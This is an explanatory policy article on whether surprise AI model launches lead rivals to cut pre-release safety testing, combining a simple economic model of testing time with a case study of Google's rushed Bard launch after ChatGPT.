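# Do surprise AI model launches shorten rivals' safety testing?

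## What would count as a launch shortening a rival's testing?

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff and some outsiders test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. The tests take days or weeks, and competitors may release their own models in the meantime. People in AI policy often worry that when one company launches a strong model without warning, the others release their own models sooner and test them less. The best-known suspected cases are Google's response to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the American response to the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025.

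Accounts of these cases often conflate four claims: that a launch date moved, that testing shrank, that a safety document came late, and that a rival's launch was the cause. Any of these can be true without the others. Knowing how a model gets from training to release helps to tell them apart.

### From a trained model to a public release

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is first trained on a huge body of text and then trained further to make it a usable assistant. Engineers save copies of the model during training, known as checkpoints or snapshots, and testing often starts on these copies before training has ended. Companies differ in the details, but the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, reduces the usual process to two stages, which are finding out what the model can do and then whether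 the safeguards are good enough.

Testing for dangerous abilities begins inside the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a safety framework, a company's written rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before release. Staff run automated tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI sets certain scores in advance, and a model that reaches one may have crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to give real help to a novice who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Staff run these tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, since refusals would hide what it can do. If doubts remain, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or tests by independent experts.

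Hired testers also try to make the model misbehave, which is called red-teaming. They look for harmful answers and for "jailbreaks", tricks that get around the model's refusals. More than 70 outside experts helped assess GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, and OpenAI used weaknesses found in earlier versions of the model to build tests for later ones (OpenAI, 2024).

Some models then go to an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR or the British government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, includes METR's account of its work. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and ran a few tests, but it based its assessment mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. Not every developer makes outside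 evaluation a fixed step. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company involves external parties where "required or appropriate".

When testing turns up faults, the company tries to fix them with more training or with filters around the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes rounds of jailbreak testing and repair, followed by checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked.

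The release then needs approval. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the model's capabilities and, if the model has crossed a threshold, a second report on safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more evaluation or propose different release conditions. Company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI published the group's verdict on o3-mini, which rated the model medium risk before safeguards. The rule in force barred the release of any model still above medium risk once safeguards were in place.

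The last step is the system card, sometimes called a model card, in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. Anthropic publishes one with each release. Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice must also submit a safety report before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Why the tested model and the released model differ

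Fixes change a model, and so does late training unrelated to safety. OpenAI's *Scope of testing*, a section of the system card for its o1 model, lists two versions, a near-final checkpoint and the release of 5 December 2024. After the near-final checkpoint, OpenAI improved how o1 followed instructions and formats, and it judged that the earlier results on dangerous abilities still applied. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that the card "was largely not testing o1". OpenAI may have been right, since the changes it listed were small, but readers can't confirm that from the older version's scores alone.

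Which version of a model gets tested varies, even within one company. All the results in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) come from a near-final checkpoint. For the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI ran its own reported tests on the final version unless it noted otherwise, but outside evaluators tested an early snapshot. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave outside assessors of its o3 model both early checkpoints and final launch candidates.

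More testing time does not necessarily solve this problem. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change enough during 20 business days of testing that the evaluators' version is too different from the one the company releases.

### Four kinds of launch

A surprise launch is a release whose date or strength rivals did not expect. An expected launch is a release or event that rivals knew or strongly suspected was coming. A launch is pre-announced if the developer discloses its date or content beforehand, publicly or in confidence. In a staggered release, selected users get the model first and everyone else gets it later.

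These labels can overlap because "surprise" and "expected" describe what rivals knew, "pre-announced" describes what the developer disclosed, and "staggered" describes who gets the model and when. A company can announce a date months ahead and still surprise its rivals with the model's strength, or brief one competitor in confidence and surprise the rest.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. A limited set of organisations had access at the start, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Whatever rivals had known beforehand, they could expect the wider release from the first day on. Anthropic instead set two levels of access for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It opened Fable to general use and kept Mythos, which has looser safeguards, for vetted users, with no promise that everyone will get Mythos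 later.

### Three ways to measure testing

The simplest measure is the testing window, the number of calendar days between testers' first access to a near-final model and its release. The European code (online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and test methods.

Published testing windows are easy to misread. The blogger miclchen, who collected them with the help of an AI model in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, cautions that access seven days before a launch does not mean seven days of testing. METR first had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, tested it for three weeks, and shared preliminary results six days before the launch. One model can also have several windows. According to press reports, OpenAI's own tests for dangers in GPT-4o lasted a single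 week, but red teamers had access to various snapshots of the model from early March to late June 2024, well after its launch on 13 May.

Another measure is effort and access, meaning how many people worked on the tests, how much computing power they had, and how much of the model they could examine. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where evaluators can only put questions to the model and read its output, from grey-box access to some of its internal workings and white-box access to all of them. They also count what the developer tells evaluators about training data, safeguards and its own test results. Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period, because some measurements of the model's internal workings give reliable results from fewer trials. But evaluators with three weeks or less usually still cannot design new tests, build their own tools or re-run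 tests that failed.

The most relevant measure is the share of planned tests that the company completed on the final model. Outsiders can seldom calculate it because companies rarely publish their test plans.

An invented example shows how far the three can diverge. A company plans 40 safety tests for each of three models.

| Model | Testing window | Effort | Planned tests completed on the final version |
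|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 10 testers, 300 tester-days | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Second | 15 days | 30 testers, 450 tester-days | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Third | 45 days | 10 testers, 450 tester-days | 20 of 40 (50%) |

A newspaper could truthfully report that the company halved its testing time for the second model, even though testing effort rose by half and testers completed slightly more of the plan. The third model had the longest testing window but was the worst tested, because engineers retrained it late and testers had time to repeat only half of their work.

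Even the last column can mislead, because the company could have cut its plan to 20 tests, finished them all and reported 100%. The completed tests should therefore be compared with the plan that stood before the rival's launch. A company may also drop a test for reasons other than haste. Anthropic left out a set of automated AI-research tests for Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already exceeded the highest human scores on many of them. Automation also shortens testing for reasons unrelated to any rival. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that more frequent releases called for tests it could run at a faster pace.

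### Four checks for every case

For a case to count as a surprise launch that shortened a rival's testing, four things must be true:

1. The rival's launch was a surprise.
2. The company's release date moved.
3. Testing shrank as a result.
4. The rival's launch was the reason.

Whether a launch surprised a company depends on what people inside the company believed beforehand. Good evidence would be internal forecasts or messages from the weeks before the launch, or testimony from the people who tracked competitors. Press reports of a coming model are evidence against surprise, though the company may still not have expected the model to be so strong. Establishing surprise matters because a company may also cut testing for fear that a rival will launch first. This is an anticipation effect, and it can occur even if no rival launches. A surprise launch can directly produce only a reaction effect,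 which is a change in testing time after a rival has launched.

Showing that a company moved its release date requires evidence of the original date, such as a launch calendar, a booking with an outside evaluator, or an employee's account of the earlier plan. A release two weeks after a rival's proves little, because the company may have chosen that date months before.

To judge whether testing shrank, the three measures should be compared with the company's earlier plan for the same model or, failing that, with its last model of similar importance. An earlier release date does not prove that testing shrank, because a company can save the time by dropping features or putting more people on the tests. A missing document does not prove it either. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, and Fortune (2025) reported that none had appeared a week after a spokesperson called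 it "forthcoming". The spokesperson also said that Google had tested the model before release. The late card broke a promise of openness, but it is consistent with either full or hurried testing.

The reason a company shortened its testing is the hardest part to establish. Companies also hurry for a conference, for investors or for a large customer, and sometimes a model is ready early. The best evidence is a message, written at the time, in which someone with a say in the decision gives the competitor's launch as the reason. Without one, the only evidence is what people said afterwards, which varies a good deal in strength.

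Sworn testimony from someone who took part in the decision is the strongest of these sources. Lying under oath is a crime, and opposing lawyers can question the witness, although memories fade and witnesses have interests of their own. Named staff who speak in public come next, because they risk their reputations and others can contradict them. However, former employees may hold a grudge, and current ones may fear for their jobs. Anonymous staff are harder to assess because, although the reporter knows who they are, readers can't judge how close they were to the decision. Several anonymous accounts that agree are much stronger evidence than one, unless they all go back to the same meeting. Allegations in a lawsuit are the weakest, because a complaint is one side's story, written to win the case, and no court has tested it yet. An internal email quoted in the complaint is evidence in its own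 right.

Dates on documents do not fit into this order, because they are the best evidence of when testers got access and when a model came out, but nearly worthless for explaining why the timing was what it was. A company's public statements are most credible when they embarrass it. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that outside testers had worked at "fairly short notice", and it had no obvious motive to invent that. OpenAI's promise in May 2024 of "additional time for safety testing before major launches" was easy to make, and on its own it is no evidence that later models got more time.

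## Why might a rival's launch shorten testing, and why might it not?

Each extra day of testing lowers the expected damage from faults the company has missed, but it also delays sales. A rival's launch, or the fear of one, changes the cost of that delay. A simple model of the decision shows that this change does not always favour shorter testing.

### How long should a company test?

Suppose a company has a finished AI model and must choose the number of days, T, to test it. With no testing at all, faults would cost the company an expected amount D in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. Testers tend to find the most obvious faults first, so each day achieves less than the one before. After T days, the remaining expected harm is

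D · e^(−T/τ)

where τ (tau) is a number of days that describes how slowly testing works. Every τ days, the remaining harm falls to about 37% of what it was. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a curve of the same shape for the chance that a developer's safety research succeeds.

Each day of delay costs c in lost sales. A rival might also launch first. If the chance of that is λ (lambda) per day, and the company would lose L if it happened, each day of waiting adds roughly λL to the expected cost. This is a fair approximation while λT is small. The total cost of testing for T days is then

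D · e^(−T/τ) + (c + λL) · T

It pays to continue as long as one more day removes more expected harm than it costs. After T days, the next day removes about (D/τ) · e^(−T/τ). Setting that equal to the daily cost and solving for T gives the best testing time:

T* = τ · ln( D / (τ(c + λL)) )

where ln is the natural logarithm. If D is smaller than τ(c + λL), the formula gives a negative number, and the company does best to release without testing.

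Now take D = 1,000, τ = 10 days, c = 2, λ = 0.005 and L = 400, with the money in millions of dollars. These numbers are invented, and only the directions and rough proportions mean anything. With no rival in sight, T* is 10 · ln 50, or about 39 days. The threat of a rival adds 0.005 × 400 = 2 to the daily cost and so doubles it. T* falls to 10 · ln 25, or about 32 days. (With the exact probability in place of the approximation, the answer is 33.)

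That loss of seven days is the anticipation effect.

### What changes once the rival has launched?

Once the rival has launched, the company no longer risks losing first place, so λL drops out of the formula. The effect on T* then depends on c, the daily cost of delay. Customers may be leaving every day for a product that the company can't yet match. If that raises c to 8, T* falls to about 25 days. But perhaps the main prize was being first, and the rival has already taken it. If so, c may stay at 2, and T* returns to 39 days.

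| Situation | Daily cost of delay | Best testing time | Expected harm remaining at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat from a rival | 2 | 39 days | 20 |
| A rival may launch first | 4 | 32 days | 40 |
| A rival has launched and is taking customers | 8 | 25 days | 80 |
| A rival has launched and the prize for being first is gone | 2 | 39 days | 20 |

So in this model, the anticipation effect always shortens testing if the company loses something by coming second. The reaction effect shortens testing if the new daily cost is higher than the old c + λL, which was 4 here, and lengthens it if the new cost is lower.

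At the best testing time, the remaining harm (last column of the table) always equals τ times the daily cost. Cutting the window from 39 days to 32 doubles the expected harm, even though it shortens testing by less than a fifth.

The timing of the rival's launch also matters, because a launch in the last days before a planned release can hardly shorten testing. Suppose the company had planned 32 days of testing and its daily cost jumps to 8 when the rival launches. If the rival launches on day 10, the company releases on day 25 and skips a week of testing. If the rival launches on day 28, the company has already tested for longer than it now wants to, so it releases at once and skips only four days.

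In the model, an unforeseen launch also has different effects from a feared one. A company that sees no threat has a λ close to zero and plans the full 39 days of testing. A rival's launch can't restore any testing time, because the company hadn't cut any out of fear. The company either keeps its plan or, if customers start to leave, cuts it by two weeks. Cuts made after a launch should therefore be largest when it was a complete surprise, because a company that feared the launch would already have cut some testing. A surprise may also lead the company to expect more of them and so shorten testing for its next model too.

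*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) presents a more elaborate model that also includes the return to slower testing. Two firms develop AI systems that become better and safer with time, and the first to release gets the larger share of the market. Once one firm has released, the other can no longer be first, so it takes as long as a firm without rivals would. However, Qi's account is not fully consistent, because it also has two equal firms releasing together at the early date.

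Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested something close to the reaction effect on pairs of people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, each participant chose between safe development, worth one step of progress, and unsafe development, worth one and a half. Unsafe development also had a higher immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a limit of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

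Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option, and neither did their general taste for risk. Those were the effects the researchers had registered in advance. In the data from 338 participants, they then found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so, and when they had fallen behind. The first finding held across several versions of the analysis. The effect of falling behind was less certain, as it just reached statistical significance in one version (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113). Players could still catch up, so the experiment resembles the case in which a rival's launch gives a company more to lose by delaying, and it can't show what a company does when it can no longer win.

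### Can more testers replace more days?

A company under pressure can also speed up its testing. Suppose it hires more testers or buys more computing power, and τ falls from 10 days to 5. With a rival still threatening to launch, the best testing time drops from 32 days to about 20. The remaining harm also drops, from 40 to 20, so the released model is safer despite the shorter testing.

If the rival then launches and the daily cost rises to 8, the company tests for about 16 days and accepts a remaining harm of 40. It would have accepted the same harm before the launch with the slower testers, so the public is no worse off even though the testing window has halved.

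This calculation is optimistic because it ignores the burden of the extra effort and assumes that all testing can be sped up. Laboratory studies can't be rushed, and engineers who find a fault late must retrain the model and test it again.

Firms also have limited testers and computing power. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which firms divide fixed resources between speed and safety, so putting more into speed leaves less for safety. But extra resources can improve safety, especially when there are few firms, because a firm with more resources can put more into both.

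### The "Researcher's Dilemma"

A company rarely knows how far along its rivals are, but the testing model treats the threat from them as a known number. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2013) analyses uncertainty about rivals' progress among scientists who compete to publish first. It begins with Charles Darwin, who wanted to give a complete account of natural selection before publishing. In 1856 he learned of a paper by Alfred Russel Wallace on the origin of new species, and he was torn between finishing his long work and rushing out a short one. When a parcel from Wallace arrived in 1858, he decided to publish a sketch of about a dozen pages.

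In their model, two researchers work in the same field. Each makes a breakthrough at a random time and keeps it secret, so neither knows whether the other already has one. Each then decides how long to develop the idea before publishing. The idea is worth nothing at first. Its value then grows at a slowing pace, peaks after a delay M, and declines. Whoever publishes first gets the idea's value at that time, and the other gets nothing.

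Bobtcheff and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, meaning one pair of strategies that neither researcher would gain by changing alone. Both researchers follow the same strategy, always developing the idea for some time but for less than M, the delay that a researcher without rivals would choose. If breakthroughs arrive at a steady rate, each researcher publishes when the percentage growth in the idea's value has slowed to the rate at which the rival makes breakthroughs, because until then waiting adds more value than it puts at risk.

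Competition can greatly shorten the wait. In their worked example, the value of an idea grows by 5% a year and researchers discount future rewards at 10% a year. A researcher with no rival waits 13.86 years. With a rival who takes one year on average to make a breakthrough, the wait falls to 0.93 years, and the expected reward falls to 9.1% of what it would be without one. More rivals shorten the wait further. By the same formula, adding a third researcher cuts it to just under six months.

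Researchers also wait longer when an idea's value grows faster, because waiting then adds more value. Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti's published version (2017) adds that being closer to the technological frontier has a similar effect and reduces the harm to quality. A researcher who makes breakthroughs more often than the other waits longer too, because the weaker rival is less of a threat. If AI companies behave the same way, the clear leader should test longest and the companies chasing it should cut testing the most.

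However, the example probably overstates the pressure on AI companies. The game ends when someone publishes, so it contains an anticipation effect but no reaction effect. The loser also gets nothing, whereas the second company to launch a chatbot can still sell it. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* similarly argues that unrealistic assumptions produce much of the bleak result in simple race models, where whoever spends more on capabilities wins. Economists have since measured how real scientists respond to races to publish.

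Competition may even slow rivals down. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) models two firms that choose when to invest in research with uncertain returns. In one equilibrium, one firm invests first and competition makes waiting less valuable. In another, both firms wait longer than a single firm would. According to Tan, Weeds compares this mutual delay to marathon runners who pace one another, each putting off the sprint. Deciding whether to start research is quite different from deciding when to release a finished AI model, but the result shows that competition does not always make firms act sooner.

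A company's own actions can also affect the threat from rivals. In the model the University of Chicago describes, a firm that credibly commits to going slower causes its competitors to slow down too. In the testing example, a commitment that halved λ would lengthen the company's own testing from 32 days to 35. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that this effect depends on what rivals can see of each other.

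### Why the company counts less harm than society does

D covers only what the company could lose. If someone uses a new model for fraud or an attack, the victims bear most of the damage, and the company pays only what courts, regulators and customers make it pay. It also can't lose more than it is worth. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic's filing for its stock market launch included little about risks to everyone else. That is to be expected in a document written for investors, but it illustrates the point, because investors' losses are the ones included in D.

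Suppose the harm to society from an untested model is 10,000, ten times the company's own D, and society loses the same 2 from each day of delay. The best testing time for society would then be about 62 days. This calculation leaves out the λL term because most of what the company loses by coming second goes to its rival. The company would test for 32 days. Its narrower view of harm accounts for 23 days of the 30-day gap, and its fear of a rival accounts for the other 7.

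Qi splits the loss from early release in the same way, but in Qi's numerical example the proportions are reversed. The best release date for society is 2.64 units of time after development starts, a firm without rivals would release at 2.40, and two competing firms release at 0.38. Nobody has measured whether Qi's example or mine is closer to the AI industry. If the gap between private and public harm is typically as large as in my example, ending the race would recover only a small part of the missing testing.

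Tan argues that even a danger large enough to destroy the company itself may make no difference to the race. In Tan's model, two developers compete to release an extremely powerful AI system, and a catastrophe harms both equally, whichever one caused it. Each developer therefore faces the same expected loss whether it goes first or second, so making the catastrophe worse does nothing to delay release. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that firms may keep racing when the expected value of success is negative, because they would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway.

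Tan's result depends on the rival being ready to release an equally unsafe system at the same time. If the rival is months behind or more careful, a company that waits does lower the total risk, so it still counts part of the harm when deciding whether to release.

### Reputation, liability and business customers

Other pressures favor a slower launch. Anything that makes a failure more damaging to the company raises D. In the invented example, doubling D to 2,000 lengthens testing under threat from 32 days back to 39, which cancels the anticipation effect. Loyal customers also favor longer testing, because they reduce L, the loss from coming second. With D at 1,000, lowering L from 400 to 100 would lengthen testing from 32 days to about 37.

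An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* said a safety failure could bring an AI company legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and less trust from business customers. The analyst expected Anthropic to have more to say about this than almost any competitor, because safety is central to its brand. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among its business risks. Its inclusion is only mild evidence of how Anthropic weighs a launch date, since S-1 filings list nearly everything that could go wrong.

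Business customers might reward careful developers more reliably than the public does, because a faulty model can embarrass them in front of their own customers. Anthropic, which has a reputation for safety, overtook OpenAI in the number of business customers in April 2026, according to Ramp figures reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The figures don't show that safety was the reason. Axios also quoted a chief executive who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Customers who would leave over price may also leave for a newer model.

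*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how far this pressure reaches the developer. In the model, one AI provider serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The agencies bear the cost of accidents, and competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The provider, however, may spend too little, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the benefit. Making the provider liable for accidents leads to a similar result. The model leaves out catastrophic risks. Business customers may therefore push a developer to fix everyday faults but put much less pressure on it to address the rare, severe dangers that many pre-release tests look for.

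Liability could in principle cover those dangers. Tan calculates that it would stop the reckless race between two developers if each were liable for the losses of both. Nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts, but Tan argues that the threat of liability would still deter developers beforehand.

Even a company with a strong reason to protect its reputation may believe that falling behind would hurt it more than a damaged reputation would. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. On that reading, Anthropic has a large D and a very large L in the testing model.

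## Did ChatGPT lead Google to cut safety review of Bard and Gemini?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had a lot to lose whether it launched a bad chatbot or none at all. Its main business was a search engine that people trusted for facts. It already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it mostly inside the company. Less than four months after ChatGPT's release, Google opened Bard to the public, reportedly against the advice of some of its own risk reviewers.

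### From ChatGPT to Bard in 111 days

At first, Google's leaders defended waiting. At a staff meeting in early December, employees asked whether the company had missed its chance with LaMDA. According to Newsio (2022), which reposted a CNBC report, chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean answered that Google had similar technology but that mistakes would hurt it more than they would hurt a start-up. Dean added that the models still made things up and were not ready for a broad rollout. Gizmodo took this to mean that Google did not plan to rush.

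That same month, management declared a "code red" over the threat to search. (OpenAI declared one of its own three years later, over Google's Gemini 3, as Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reported.)

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Pichai (2023) wrote in *An important next step on our AI journey* that Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA and would go to "trusted testers" first and to the public "in the coming weeks". The next day, Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology, and Mollman (2023) reported that the speed of this rollout surprised Google. Bard then made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope in a demonstration video, and the share price of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell sharply.

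Employees were uneasy too. At another staff meeting, on 2 March, one of them called the AI launch a "knee-jerk reaction". Pichai disagreed, and Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, said that Bard "has not launched" and that Google was still testing it, according to Mollman (2023), in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*. On 21 March, Google opened a public waitlist in the United States and Britain. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, called Bard "an early experiment" and said that it could present false information confidently. They also described a few safeguards, such as a cap on conversation length.

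### How much did ChatGPT surprise Google?

The technology behind ChatGPT was no surprise to Google. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the type of neural network ChatGPT runs on, and consumers could try a limited version of LaMDA from August 2022. For years, employees had sent memos about adding chat to the search engine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), which drew on interviews by The Washington Post. In an April 2026 interview covered by PPC Land, Pichai said that Google had conceived the same product, but that the internal version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and Google had a higher bar for releasing it.

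Google's leaders seem to have misjudged the public's appetite for a chatbot with obvious flaws. Meta had released a similar chatbot, Blenderbot, three months before ChatGPT, but few people cared. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said it was boring "because it was made safe". ChatGPT gained more than a million users in five days. In 2025, Pichai compared the experience to working on video search in 2006 when YouTube "came out of nowhere", NDTV reported. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things, according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*.

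These are memories from years later, and an executive might prefer to look cautious rather than slow. The events of December 2022 are better evidence. Google's leaders defended waiting and then declared an emergency in the same month, which they are unlikely to have done if they had planned for a rival's chatbot. So ChatGPT probably passes the first check, that the rival's launch was a surprise. But its popularity alarmed Google more than its launch date or technical strength did. If the public had ignored ChatGPT as it ignored Blenderbot, Google would have had little reason to react.

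### Did Google bring Bard forward?

A Google employee who worked on AI told Fortune (2023) in February 2023 that the company had sped up its AI projects and was "trying to respond super quickly". Pichai said in 2025 that Google's chatbot still had many problems when ChatGPT was released, and that in a different world Google would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line". He seems to be admitting that ChatGPT forced an early launch, but Bard opened almost four months after ChatGPT, so if he was counting from November 2022, Google may have launched at about the time it would have chosen anyway.

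Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, told The Washington Post that the company had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022, which would make Bard late. But Lemoine is best known for believing that LaMDA was sentient, and his claim fits poorly with Dean's statement in December 2022 that the technology was not ready.

Dean's statement is also the best reason to think that Google moved up Bard's launch, because the company announced Bard only about two months later. Pichai told staff at the same meeting that Google had "a lot" planned for 2023, so it probably would have launched some kind of chatbot that year anyway. ChatGPT probably brought the launch forward, but nobody outside Google can tell by how much without seeing the earlier launch calendar.

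### What Google's reviewers found

Most of what outsiders know about Bard's safety review comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which also appeared in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Bloomberg's reporters spoke to 18 current and former Google workers and saw internal documents.

In December 2022, the month of the code red, Google's head of AI governance, Jen Gennai, called a meeting of the responsible innovation group, which checked products against the company's AI principles. She told the group that faster releases might require compromises. Google scored each product's readiness in several categories, and engineers still had to reach 100% in some, such as child safety. But for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai said that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch, instead of 99%. Employees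 said Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive new products' faults if the company called them "experiments".

Shortly before the public launch, Google asked its staff to try Bard. One tester called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its scuba diving advice could kill. In February, an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many of them agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

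In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard could cause harm and was not ready. Gennai overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards.

Gennai disputed part of this. She said the decision wasn't hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks before passing the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders decided to go ahead with what she called "a limited experimental launch", with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. A Google spokesperson said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that applied its AI principles. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

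The employees' messages are strong evidence of what testers thought at the time, because Bloomberg saw internal documents. The evidence that Gennai overruled her team is weaker, since it comes from anonymous sources and she describes her part differently. But she did not deny in her published reply that the reviewers had advised against a launch. On either account, people above the reviewers decided to go ahead after reading about the risks.

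### Did Google shorten Bard's testing or set its findings aside?

Bloomberg's evidence is mainly about findings that Google set aside. Staff tested Bard, and the risk team finished an evaluation. More weeks of the same tests would have helped little if the people in charge were willing to launch despite the results.

A lower threshold has a similar effect to shorter testing, because in both cases a company releases a product with more faults. Google has not explained how it calculated its fairness scores. If a score was the share of test cases that a product passed, lowering the threshold from 99% to 80 or 85% would allow 15 to 20 failures in every 100 cases instead of one. Comparing only the number of days spent on testing would not reveal this change, because Google could lower the threshold without shortening the tests.

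Bard's testing period doesn't look especially short. Trusted testers had access from 6 February, 43 days (about 30 working days) before the public launch. That is more than the 20 business days in the European code of practice, which was written later and for more capable models. But the testers were there to give feedback of all kinds, and many may never have looked for dangers.

There is some evidence that Google also shortened the review itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer cited a New York Times report that the company had proposed a "green lane" to speed up the assessment and reduction of potential harms. Google made the proposal in response to ChatGPT, but the report does not show that Bard went through the green lane. Employees told Bloomberg in general terms that fast development left too little time to study possible harms. The responsible AI team also lost at least three people in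 January 2023, including its head of governance and programmes, when Google and its parent company laid off about 12,000 workers. That reduced the staff available for review, though the layoffs affected the whole company.

The most direct claim comes from an anonymous former employee in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, who said some of Bard's early results worried employees. They wanted to examine its data and embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words, and one of them suggested building a tool to find out what the model had learned. The former employee recalled that the answer was no, because Google had to get to market and was "losing to ChatGPT".

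If this account is accurate, Google refused a safety check and gave a rival's launch as the reason. But it comes from one unnamed person, who was looking back after about a year and didn't say who refused. A Google spokesperson said the claims were old, reflected the view of a single former employee and misrepresented how Google launches AI products. The check was also a new idea, so refusing it doesn't prove that Google cut anything from an existing test plan.

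It is unclear how much review there was to cut. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for certain sensitive topics and some work in the cloud division. The former employee said reviews ran on an online form, usually had no deadline and often went to people without a technical background. Product teams could refuse reviewers' requests to run tests. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company dismissed her, said the people who warned of harms had never had much power. ChatGPT may therefore have weakened a process that was already easy to bypass.

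The evidence on Google's reason is better. In the month of the code red, Gennai linked the compromises to the pace of releases, and she had a say in what followed. Gebru's explanation is much like the testing model in the previous section. She thought Google had been slow because it had no business reason to risk its reputation until ChatGPT threatened its core business. By March, Microsoft's new Bing had added to the pressure, so Google's leaders were probably not thinking only of ChatGPT when they approved the launch.

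Bard comes close to passing all four checks. The surprise and the reason are fairly well supported, and the release date probably moved. The third check, that testing shrank, is doubtful. Google lowered its standards and launched despite its reviewers' warnings, but only the former employee's account and the proposed green lane suggest that it tested less.

### The Gemini image generator

Google launched its Gemini models in December 2023, more than a year after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its strongest model at the time, in March of that year, just as Bard was opening to the public (Fortune, 2023). By December, neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 could still have been a surprise. Google also renamed the Bard chatbot Gemini in February 2024, and later accounts have sometimes confused Bard's launch with that of the Gemini models.

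That same month, users found that Gemini's image generator drew racially diverse Nazis and gave other historical figures the wrong ethnicity. Google paused it, and Pichai told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable". Brin said soon afterwards that the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*). His admission is credible because it embarrassed his own company. But he didn't blame a rival or say that Google had cut the testing short.

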